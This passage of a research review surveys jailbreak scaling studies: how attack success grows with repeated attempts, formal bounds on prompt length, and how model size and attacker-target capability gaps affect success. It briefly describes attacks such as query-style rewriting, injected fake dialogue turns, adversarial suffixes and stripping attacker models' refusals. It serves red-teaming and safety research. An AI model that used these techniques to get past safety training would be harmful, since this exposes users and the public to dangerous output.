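Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears if and only if the density of p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, so p need not follow a Beta distribution. The distribution of the easier goals does not affect the exponent. This result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every goal on that model within the budget, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable goals to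 slow the rise in the average success rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta model into a forecasting method. They make n attempts at each goal, estimate a and b from the number of successes, and extrapolate to a larger budget N with

unbroken share at N ≈ unbroken share at n × (n/N)^a.

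Feng and colleagues tested their method with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the independent-attempt formula directly to each goal's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. With random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.4%, and the direct calculation predicted 77.2%.

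The same experiments show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random text changes when each had one attempt. With 15 attempts each, random changes did better, and with 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the suffixes. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two jailbreaks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

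### Disagreement over the power law

Later work disputes whether the power law holds at large budgets. The competing accounts are easier to compare if we replace each goal's p with its barrier,

E = −log p.

A goal with a barrier of 3 succeeds on about 5% of attempts, and a goal with a barrier of 7 on about 0.1%. Goals still unmet after N attempts mostly have a barrier above log N. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly goals become rarer as the barrier rises. Under the Beta model, the share of goals with a barrier above E falls roughly as e^(−aE), which produces the power law.

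Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a different pattern when they added adversarial text to the requests. Without the added text, the unbroken share followed a power law. With it, the share could fall much faster:

unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

They proved that the exponential factor appears when the chance of a safe reply is at most e^(−μ) for every goal, so that no goal is perfectly safe. In terms of barriers, this sets an upper limit on E. For example, if attacks on even the hardest goal succeed 1% of the time, at most about 0.004% of goals can be expected to survive 1,000 attempts.

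Halder and colleagues use a toy model from the physics of spin glasses (magnets with disordered interactions) to explain how added text could have this effect. In this model, a reply is a string of binary values that falls into one of many clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added text shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law, while a strong shift gives every request some minimum chance of an unsafe reply. The toy model shows that such a mechanism is possible, but it differs greatly from a real language model.

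They also compared a stronger target, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Attack success stayed close to a power law on the stronger model but not on the Llama model. This fits their view that the pattern depends on the strength of the attack relative to the target's safety training. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. The added text came from the gradient-based suffix search and AutoDAN, so the full attack was not query-only either.

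*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential regime. Biroli's model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over energy barriers. In the model, each goal has a fixed barrier that safety training raised, plus a second barrier whose height varies with each random alteration of the prompt. For an attack that takes one reply per altered prompt, only the goal's overall barrier E matters, and E approximately follows a normal distribution across goals.

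The failure formula follows in two steps. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), and p is e^(−E) by definition. Averaging over a normal distribution of barriers then gives

unbroken share ≈ average over ξ of exp(−N × e^(−μ_E + σ_E × ξ)),

where ξ is a standard normal variable. The mean barrier μ_E is the average of E over all goals, and a higher value means that a typical goal is harder to break. The spread σ_E is the standard deviation of E, and a higher value means that the goals differ more in difficulty.

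The upper tail of a normal distribution falls faster than e^(−aE) for any a, so this model does not produce a fixed power law. Instead, the local exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts, N. Biroli measured this exponent on 400 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 10,000 altered copies of each, and found values of 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000.

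Biroli's model also made better long-range forecasts than the Beta model. When both were fitted to at most 100 attempts, its predictions of the unbroken share up to 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.6 for the Beta model on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.9 on the 7B model. On the 3B model, the two did equally well up to about 300 attempts. This is probably why the Beta model worked so well for Feng and colleagues, whose forecasts went no further than 1,000.

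Biroli attributes the exponential regime to short lists of goals. Once the attack has broken nearly all the goals on a finite list, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest one, whose chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially. When Biroli tested this on random subsets of the 400 requests, the smaller subsets switched to exponential decline earlier, as the explanation predicts.

This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues, since Biroli did not test their adversarial text. The same explanation might well cover their results, though. A stronger attack breaks most of the list sooner, so the hardest goal would start to determine the decline at a smaller N. Testing longer lists of goals could help settle the question. If the list causes the switch to exponential decline, the switch should come later as the list grows. If the attack instead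 gives every possible goal some minimum chance of success, the switch should eventually stop shifting later.

Errors by the judge can also create an exponential regime. A judge that wrongly marks some share of safe replies as harmful gives every goal a minimum apparent chance of success, which is the condition in the theorem of Halder and colleagues. When Biroli used his main judge, IBM's open classifier Granite Guardian, the hardest goal for the 3B model began to dominate after only about 110 attempts. But on the 20 hardest goals, Biroli checked 97 replies that only Granite Guardian had flagged and found just 2 harmful. With a stricter classifier, the switch in the fitted model came at about 20,000 attempts.

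If the ceiling in Wang and colleagues' saturating exponential is below 100%, some goals have an infinite barrier, meaning that attacks on them never succeed. The curve also covers adaptive attacks, in which each attempt depends on earlier ones, so a good fit there would not contradict a model of independent attempts.

### How the ranking of two models depends on the budget

Biroli's fitted values for two sizes of Qwen2.5 show how much the spread matters. The 3-billion-parameter model has a mean barrier of 3.07 and a spread of 0.55. The 7-billion-parameter model has a mean barrier of 4.40 and a spread of 1.76. Putting these values into the failure formula gives the following success rates:

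| Attempts per goal | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 23% |
| 100 | 97% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

A test with one attempt per goal would show almost no difference between the 3B and 7B models, but a test with 100 attempts would make the 7B model look much safer. On a goal with the mean barrier, 4.6% of attempts succeed against the 3B model and 1.2% against the 7B model. But the 7B model's goals vary so much in difficulty that a few very easy ones raise its one-attempt average nearly to the 3B model's. About 41% of attempts succeed on a goal two standard deviations below the 7B model's mean barrier. The 7B model also has many very hard goals, which keep its success rate down at 100 attempts.

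Biroli concludes that, at a given mean barrier, a wide spread of barriers makes a model weaker against a few attempts but stronger against very many. Whether developers should want a wide spread depends on which goals are easy, since a model that reveals its most dangerous information on the first try is not safe, even if other goals are difficult.

The table does not measure the effect of size. Biroli added random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and set the amount separately for each model so that the median goal succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. The similar success rates at one attempt are therefore partly a result of the design. The amount of noise also strongly affects the fitted values. In a separate test on 100 requests, the 3B model's mean barrier fell from 6.77 at the weakest noise level to 3.18 at the strongest, while the gap between the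 two models in the main experiment was only 1.33.

The ranking also depends on the judge. If a success requires both of Biroli's classifiers to agree, the mean barrier and spread become 7.56 and 1.40 for the 3B model and 6.74 and 2.25 for the 7B model. The formula then gives success rates at 100 attempts of about 11% for the 3B model and 27% for the 7B model, so the larger model looks easier to break. Biroli also labelled a sample of the 3B model's replies by hand and estimated that only 14% of the replies that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful. The 97% in the table is therefore much higher than the rate at which an attacker would get real help.

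Adding noise to token vectors requires access to the model's internals, so the main experiments were not query-only. Biroli repeated the experiment on the 3B model, changing characters in the prompt instead, as in the original Best-of-N attack. The fitted values changed, but barriers still followed a normal distribution. The mathematical model has not been shown to apply to attacks such as PAIR, in which later prompts depend on earlier replies.

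With the same amount of noise, the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction and safety training had a mean barrier of 0.72, which corresponds to success on nearly half of all attempts. The trained version had a mean barrier of 4.40. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so training alone made the difference.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

All these models estimate how often an attack succeeds. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead ask whether a successful prompt must exist. Within their framework, some prompt will bring out "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model" (abstract), where "finite" means above zero.

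The theorem itself needs more than a non-zero probability. It treats the model, before it receives any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a weight α above zero, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The theorem then makes two assumptions:

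- The average score of P₋ is at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before it.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text generated by P₋, the log-probability of each new sentence is on average higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β.

Under these assumptions, for any small ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

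(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof works because a prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. The odds in favour of P₋ start at α/(1 − α), and each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies them by roughly e^β, so even a tiny α offers limited protection. If α is one in a hundred million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 4.4, so five sentences are enough. Making α ten times smaller raises the bound by less than half a sentence.

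Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. If the developer puts a fixed safety instruction before the user's prompt, the bound grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound grows by just (log n)/β sentences. The attacker needs more text in a conversation, because each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for P₊. This fits the design of Crescendo, which removes refusals from the target's conversation before trying again.

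Whether the theorem applies to a real model depends mainly on the assumption about P₋. A model that samples from its full distribution gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, but this doesn't mean it contains a component that behaves badly after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues point out that any mixture can be divided into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part. It is much harder to show that the worse part stays bad in every context and remains distinguishable from the rest.

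Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only the length of a prompt that works. It doesn't give an attack success rate or bound the number of queries an attacker would need to find such a prompt. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from the component P₋, which an attacker cannot sample from separately. Prompts that work could be short but extremely rare among the prompts an attacker might try.

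Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show an unwanted behaviour and gave text from this copy to the ordinary chat model. After a few sentences, the ordinary model began to behave like the copy, roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the attack needed a fine-tuned copy of the target, which a query-only attacker does not have.

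The theorem also does not predict how robustness changes with size, since the bound does not include the number of parameters. Size could affect the bound only through α and β. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the pretrained version of the model, they estimated β to be about a fifth of its value for the chat version. They suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour less probable but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right prompt. If larger models had both a smaller α and a larger β, the bound on prompt length could rise or fall.

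## Experiments that compare sizes within one model family

The mathematical models do not predict how robustness changes with size, so researchers have to measure it. They usually run one attack against several sizes of the same model family, assuming that size is the main difference between the models.

Larger models were harder to attack in some experiments and easier in others, and in one recent study mid-sized models were the easiest. Two of the research teams did at least part of the training themselves and could treat every size alike, while the others downloaded finished models and had to assume that the developer had trained every size the same way.

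### People attacking three sizes of one model

In an early study at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, trained language models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and made four kinds of chat assistant from each:

- The plain model had one example conversation to imitate and no safety measures.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
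- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies to each message, and a separate preference model picked the two least harmful.
- The reinforcement-learning model trained against the same kind of preference model.

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They tried to make the assistant say something bad in open-ended conversations on topics they chose, without knowing which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. They made 38,961 attacks. Most combinations of model size and type received between 1,151 and 3,081, but the 52B prompted model received 17,739 because those conversations supplied the training data for the preference models.

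Ganguli and colleagues had the crowdworkers rate their own success from 0 to 4. They also used a preference model to score the harmlessness of every reply, and took the worst reply's score as the score for the whole conversation. On the harmlessness score, larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

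The first result is better known but harder to interpret. These models were trained to score well with a preference model, so a good harmlessness score partly shows that the training achieved its objective. Ganguli and colleagues also matched the size of the preference model to the size of the assistant, using a 52B preference model to train the 52B assistant and a 2.7B one to train the 2.7B assistant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the better preference model. In addition, all the preference models were trained on replies from the 52B prompted model, which may have suited the largest assistant best.

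The crowdworkers' ratings avoid these problems but are noisy. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. This much disagreement could easily hide a modest effect of model size.

The type of safety measure made a clearer difference than size. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, as measured by the harmlessness score, and reinforcement learning caught up only at 52B. Neither the rejection-sampling models nor the plain ones showed a trend with size, so even a small model with rejection sampling did better than a large plain one. The researchers suspect it did so largely by being evasive.

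The trend also depends on which attacks the crowdworkers thought to try. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that role-play could get harmful replies from the reinforcement-learning model, but they found no such attacks in the crowdworkers' data. Someone with a better method may therefore easily attack a model that the crowdworkers found difficult.

Manual attacks are slow and expensive, so later studies mostly automated them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) thought earlier evaluations of automated attacks lacked breadth, comparability and robust metrics, so they built a standard test, *HarmBench*, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Most later size comparisons still used their own judges and settings, so their results are hard to reconcile.

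### Attacks on classifiers of many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested a far wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia, an open family built for research, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tasks involved classification rather than jailbreaks. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, or checking whether two passwords match. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an example it had previously classified correctly.

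Classification is useful for this purpose because success is unambiguous and even tiny models can do the tasks. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly, whereas the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model refused only about 56% of harmful requests before any attack. Comparing refusals over the same range of sizes would have mixed up robustness with basic competence.

The study used three attacks, each of which adds text to the end of the input:

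- RandomToken adds ten random tokens and tries again with ten new ones until it succeeds or the budget runs out. It is query-only.
- BEAST builds a suffix of 25 tokens, one at a time, and keeps the seven candidates that bring the target closest to the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues call it black-box, but it needs the target's probabilities and is therefore grey-box.
- The gradient-based suffix search is white-box. The researchers ran it separately on every example, which makes it very strong.

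Among models without any safety training, larger ones were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the suffix search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models seemed more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. The other two attacks produced similar patterns on Pythia.

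Only RandomToken is directly relevant to query-only attacks, but its targets were classifiers. It is also a weak attack that does not use the target's replies. The result still shows that extra parameters do not automatically make a model robust, even when the researchers control the last stage of training.

Howe and colleagues ran one test of jailbreaks, using the suffix search on the finished Qwen2.5 chat models. Larger models were steadily more robust, which the researchers attribute to the developer's safety training. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the smallest model was tested on fewer requests, presumably the most obviously harmful ones. This should have made the smallest model look more robust than it was, so the selection probably does not explain why larger models did better.

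#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. Howe and colleagues generated 200 new attacked examples in each round and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from clean data and a growing pool of attacks. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of the suffix search from above 90% to below 20%.

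Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation. A model with ten times the parameters would have to reach that level in about a tenth of the rounds to use the same amount of computation, and the larger models did not learn that much faster. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

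Size also helped when the attack changed a little. Large Pythia models trained against text added at the end of an email kept most of their robustness when the attack text moved to a point 90% of the way through, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. But when the attack text came at the beginning, no size was reliably robust. In contrast, training against RandomToken helped small models resist the suffix search somewhat and did little for large ones.

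The paper also compares the costs of attack and defence. For each Pythia model, the researchers estimated how much computation an attacker needs to achieve a 2% success rate on spam after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relationship is roughly a straight line, which means that

attack cost ≈ k × (defence cost)^s.

The exponent s was below 1 at every size tested, which gave the attacker the advantage. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute used for defence would increase the compute the attacker needs by only about 41%. However, larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the shift continues. This is an extrapolation from a spam classifier and a white-box attack, so it is weak evidence about how much effort it takes to jailbreak a chatbot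 through its replies.

### Four attacks on released models

The other studies attacked models that their developers had already safety-trained. Three of these studies used query-only attacks and the same list of 520 harmful requests.

QueryAttack rewrites a request in the style of a database query or computer code. In *Making Them a Malicious Database*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) expected this to work because safety training mostly uses ordinary language. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. When the attack could imitate any programming language, it succeeded on 88.89% of requests to the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and 92.91% of requests to the 70B version. The researchers conclude that larger models are no better defended against the attack and may be more at risk.

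Dialogue Injection adds invented earlier turns to the conversation, including turns attributed to the model. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, tested two versions. The first shows the model the opening of a compliant answer, and the second gives it another task before it reaches the harmful request. They scored the replies with an open safety classifier and report that success rose with model size in every family except Llama 3, where it fell sharply.

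ObscurePrompt combines several familiar jailbreak instructions with a request and has GPT-4 reword the result in obscure language. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried five such prompts per request and counted a success if any reply lacked the usual refusal phrases. The attack succeeded less often on the larger version of both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The paper presents this as a scaling law, based on two sizes in each family.

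*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a white-box attack rather than a query-only one, but the study is valuable because it includes at least five sizes from each of three model families. The researchers trained a language model to write attack prompts, then used each target's gradients to improve 169 of them separately for that target. They converted the results back into text before the final test. Success was highest at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Google's Gemma 3.

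The table compares these results. For studies that tested two sizes, the last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of requests.

| Attack | Family | Success rate by size | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueryAttack | Llama 3.1 | 8B: 88.9%; 70B: 92.9% | +4.0 (0.5 to 7.5) |
| Dialogue Injection, second version | Llama 3.1 | 8B: 65.4%; 70B: 73.5% | +8.1 (2.5 to 13.7) |
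| Dialogue Injection, second version | Gemma 2 | 9B: 28.7%; 27B: 39.4% | +10.7 (5.0 to 16.4) |
| Dialogue Injection, second version | Llama 3 | 8B: 60.2%; 70B: 22.5% | −37.7 (−43.2 to −32.2) |
| ObscurePrompt | Llama 2 | 7B: 66.6%; 70B: 50.8% | −15.8 (−21.7 to −9.9) |
| ObscurePrompt | Llama 3 | 8B: 31.1%; 70B: 25.5% | −5.5 (−11.0 to −0.1) |
| JailBound | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 38.4%; 14B: 71.6%; 32B: 26.4% | highest in the middle |
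| JailBound | Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 28.2%; 9B: 71.6%; 27B: 45.0% | highest in the middle |
| JailBound | Gemma 3 | 1B: 24.4%; 12B: 65.4%; 27B: 37.4% | highest in the middle |

#### How much of the conflict is chance

The intervals come from the standard formula for the difference between two proportions,

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates on the smaller and larger model and n is the number of requests. For QueryAttack, p₁ is 0.8889, p₂ is 0.9291 and n is 520. The square root comes to 0.0178, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.5 points around the difference of 4.0. The true difference on similar requests could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the reported figure. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Both models faced the same requests, so a paired comparison of the individual results would probably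 give a narrower interval.

The ObscurePrompt result for Llama 3 is similarly marginal, but the other differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. The drop from 14B to 32B in JailBound is also far outside the margin of error, with a confidence interval of about 36 to 55 points based on 169 attacks per model.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty about how the same two models would compare on other requests of the same kind. Testing more requests would narrow the intervals, but would not show whether another 8B and 70B pair would differ in the same direction. Each family with two sizes provides only one comparison for a claim about size in general.

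#### One pair of models, opposite results

Results also conflict within a single model family. Meng and colleagues also ran older attacks for comparison, and whether Llama 3 70B was more robust than Llama 3 8B depended on the attack. With one query per request and the same judge, the success rate of the first version of Dialogue Injection fell from 57.1% on the 8B model to 1.0% on the 70B model. The success rate of PAIR rose from 0.6% to 11.7%, and that of an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction rose from 5.0% to 12.3%.

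Huang and colleagues found the same split. ObscurePrompt did worse on larger models, while PAIR's success rate rose from 8.2% on the smaller Llama 2 model to 15.1% on the larger one, and from 8.3% to 14.7% for Llama 3. In Meng and colleagues' main test, PAIR also did better on the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but this pattern mostly disappeared on their shortest list, which had 100 requests. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, size made almost no difference to PAIR's success. These results show no sign that larger models resist PAIR better, and some sign that they are more vulnerable to it.

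Small changes to an attack can also reverse which model size is more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues tested the four jailbreak instructions in ObscurePrompt one at a time, and three of them worked better on Llama 3 70B than on Llama 3 8B. With all four combined, the attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests to the 8B model and 22.5% of requests to the 70B model. Several familiar tricks together may be easier for the larger model to detect than a single one, but the experiment does not test this.

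In Dialogue Injection, Meng and colleagues describe Gemma 2 as one of the families in which success rises with size, which hides such differences. The second version of the attack did succeed more often on the larger Gemma model on the main list. But the first version did slightly worse on the larger model on all three lists, and the second version also did worse on the shortest list, falling from 37% to 29%. That list has only 100 requests, so the second version's drop could be chance.

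#### More refusals but more successes

QueryAttack's success rose slightly with size even though the 70B model refused more often than the 8B model (4.41% compared with 2.87%). If no reply counted as both a refusal and a full success, then 8.2% of the 8B model's replies were neither, compared with 2.7% of the 70B model's. On that assumption, when the 70B model did answer, its answer was more likely to earn the top score for harm.

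A success rate that counts only the most harmful answers therefore depends on both the model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well. Size could affect these in opposite directions. The keyword test in ObscurePrompt counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so it depends much less on ability. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, although they also used different attacks on different generations of Llama.

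#### The peaks in the middle

JailBound reports that attack success on Qwen2.5 rises from 57.8% at 7B to 71.6% at 14B, then falls to 26.4% at 32B. Two studies of this family could therefore use sound methods and reach opposite conclusions, if one compared 7B with 14B and the other compared 14B with 32B. Most of the studies in the table test only two sizes, so they cannot detect a peak between them.

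Attack success against Qwen2.5 did not rise smoothly to its peak. It fell from 38.4% at 0.5B to 19.8% at 1.5B, then jumped to 51.2% at 3B. Differences in how the developer trained each model seem a more likely cause than size alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity may affect both how well it understands a complicated attack and how well it recognises the harmful intent, but they did not test this and warn against inferring a threshold from the curve.

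In the same study, Wu and colleagues also ran a test closer to a query-only attack, sending every model the original prompts from before the gradient-based improvement. These succeeded much less often, but the middle sizes still tended to be the most vulnerable. In Qwen3.5, success was 10.4% at 0.8B, 35.4% at 9B and 15.8% at 27B. In Gemma 3, it was 6.4% at 1B, 22.4% at 12B and 12.2% at 27B. In Qwen2.5, the rates at 3B, 7B and 14B were all between 16% and 19%, too close to identify a peak with 169 prompts. White-box access therefore does not fully explain the pattern, at least in two of the families.

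### What else changes with size

Comparing sizes within a family assumes that everything else stays the same. Meng and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, treating models of one family as having consistent safety training because the same team released them in the same period. When Llama 3 did not fit their trend, they dropped the assumption to explain the exception. Meta gives March 2023 as the end date of the 8B model's training data and December 2023 as that of the 70B model's, so the larger model may have had newer safety data. That explanation is reasonable, but a similar difference could just as well explain the rise in the other families.

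The larger Llama 3 model resisted some attacks much better but did worse against others, possibly because the newer safety data covered only some of the attacks. Nobody outside Meta can easily check this, because developers rarely publish the safety data they used for each size. A family can also include models from different generations. For example, JailBound's results for Llama rise steadily from 1B to 11B, but three of those models belong to Llama 3.2 and the other to Llama 3.1.

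A second difficulty is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may reproduce some of the larger model's behavior, including its refusals, and so appear more robust than it would without distillation. Howe and colleagues found smaller differences between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. This is partly because the Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes, but they also suspect that Qwen2.5's training data, much of which came from larger models, contributed. If they are right, comparisons within modern families tend to understate the effect of size, whether larger models are more or less robust.

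An attack's settings may suit one model size better than others. Wu and colleagues compared versions of their method on the 14B model of Qwen2.5 and used the same number of steps and the same step size for every target. They also built their prompt-writing model from a 14B Qwen2.5 model. These choices may have contributed to the 14B chat model being the most vulnerable in that family. However, the original prompts worked slightly less well on it than on the 7B model, so any such advantage must have come from the gradient-based stage. Nor would this advantage explain why vulnerability peaked at 9B and 12B in the other two families.

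Researchers who train their own models can remove some of these problems. Ganguli and colleagues knew what safety data each model had received, and Howe and colleagues gave every classifier the same examples. But in Ganguli's study the quality of the reward changed with model size, and in Howe's the developer of Qwen2.5 had still chosen the pretraining data. Neither team tested an automated query-only attack that adapts to the target's replies, such as PAIR, on chat models of several sizes with the same safety training. That experiment would come closest to isolating the effect of size, but training the models would cost far more than downloading finished ones.

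Researchers who compare sizes within one model family must still choose an attacker model. Meng and colleagues ran PAIR with a stronger attacker than Chao and colleagues did, and with ten queries it succeeded on 31.7% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 4% in the original paper. They attribute the higher rate to the stronger attacker, but the judge and the list of requests also differed. When researchers use the same attacker against every size, the targets become more capable relative to the attacker as they get larger. A fall in attack success could mean that large models are robust, or only that the attacker was too weak for them.

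## Experiments that pair weaker and stronger attackers and targets

Researchers have to vary both the attacker and the target to find out whether a target is robust or only too capable for one attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, which included 29 targets. They ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on the first 50 goals from HarmBench and allowed up to 25 attempts at each goal.

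Before the tests, the researchers removed the attacker models' own refusals. Many safety-trained models refuse to write jailbreaks, so a capable attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried several attacker models and found that only Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complied across the full list of goals. The other models completed mostly weak attacks, because they tended to refuse to write stronger ones.

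### The capability gap

Once attackers no longer refused, their success rose almost linearly with their capability, which Panfilov and colleagues measured by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Scores on its social science questions also correlated with attack success, so they argue that developers should measure how persuasive their models are. A target's vulnerability fell steeply once its capability passed the attacker's.

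Four early Llama models were outliers. Heavy safety training is a likely cause, since Llama-2-7B resisted PAIR and TAP from the start even though it is a weak model by later standards.

The judge inside the attack mattered less than the attacker. A better judge made the attack better at selecting its best prompt but did not raise ASR@25. This is slightly surprising for TAP, which relies on the judge's scores throughout its search. The result suggests that writing a working prompt is harder than recognising one, and that the attacker model's ability to write one is the main limit on these attacks.

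Panfilov and colleagues summarise the results in a curve. They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker score) − logit(target score),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the errors, counts nearly four times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.55. The median curve is then

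ASR = sigmoid(1.73 × gap − 0.79),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1.

An attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.490, and a target that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.405, so the gap is 0.895. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives 0.76, and the sigmoid of 0.76 is about 0.68. The table gives the same calculation for two stronger targets.

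| Target's score | Gap for an attacker at 0.62 | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.895 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.85 | −1.245 | 5% |

An evenly matched attacker therefore succeeds on fewer than a third of goals. An attacker would need a score of about 0.72 to reach a 50% success rate against a target that scores 0.62.

The curve does not fit all the evidence from single model families. According to the curve, a fixed attacker should do worse against a family's larger, more capable models, but Meng et al. and Huang et al. found that PAIR mostly did somewhat better against the larger versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Unusual safety training might explain the results for the older Llama models, but it is a less convincing explanation for Gemma 2.

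### Why a size ratio is harder to interpret

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, compared models by size instead of capability. They simulated over 6,000 multi-turn exchanges between attackers and targets of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, using tasks from JailbreakBench, a standard list. Three model judges scored the harm in the replies. Average harm rose with the logarithm of the ratio of attacker size to target size, with a correlation of 0.51, so this measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in average harm (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

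The direction agrees with Panfilov's result, but the ratio combines two quantities that could have quite different effects:

log(attacker size / target size) = log(attacker size) − log(target size).

Suppose the target's size made no difference and harm had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of the attacker's size. If the logarithms of attacker and target size varied independently and equally widely, the correlation between harm and the logarithm of the attacker-to-target size ratio would be 0.72 / √2, or 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if the attacker's size made no difference and harm had a correlation of −0.72 with the logarithm of the target's size. Small models would be as safe as large ones in the first case but much easier to attack in the second.

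Separating the two possibilities requires a model with a coefficient for each side, such as

harm = a + b × log(attacker size) − c × log(target size).

The ratio would be a reasonable summary if b and c were about equal, but a correlation with the ratio alone cannot show that they are.

Nathanson and colleagues report that average harm varied more across attackers (a variance of 0.18) than across targets (0.10), which suggests that the choice of attacker mattered more. But the attackers' size may not be the reason. The more often an attacker refused to take part, the less harm it produced, with a rank correlation of −0.93. If the smaller attackers also refused more often, those refusals would explain some of the apparent effect of size.

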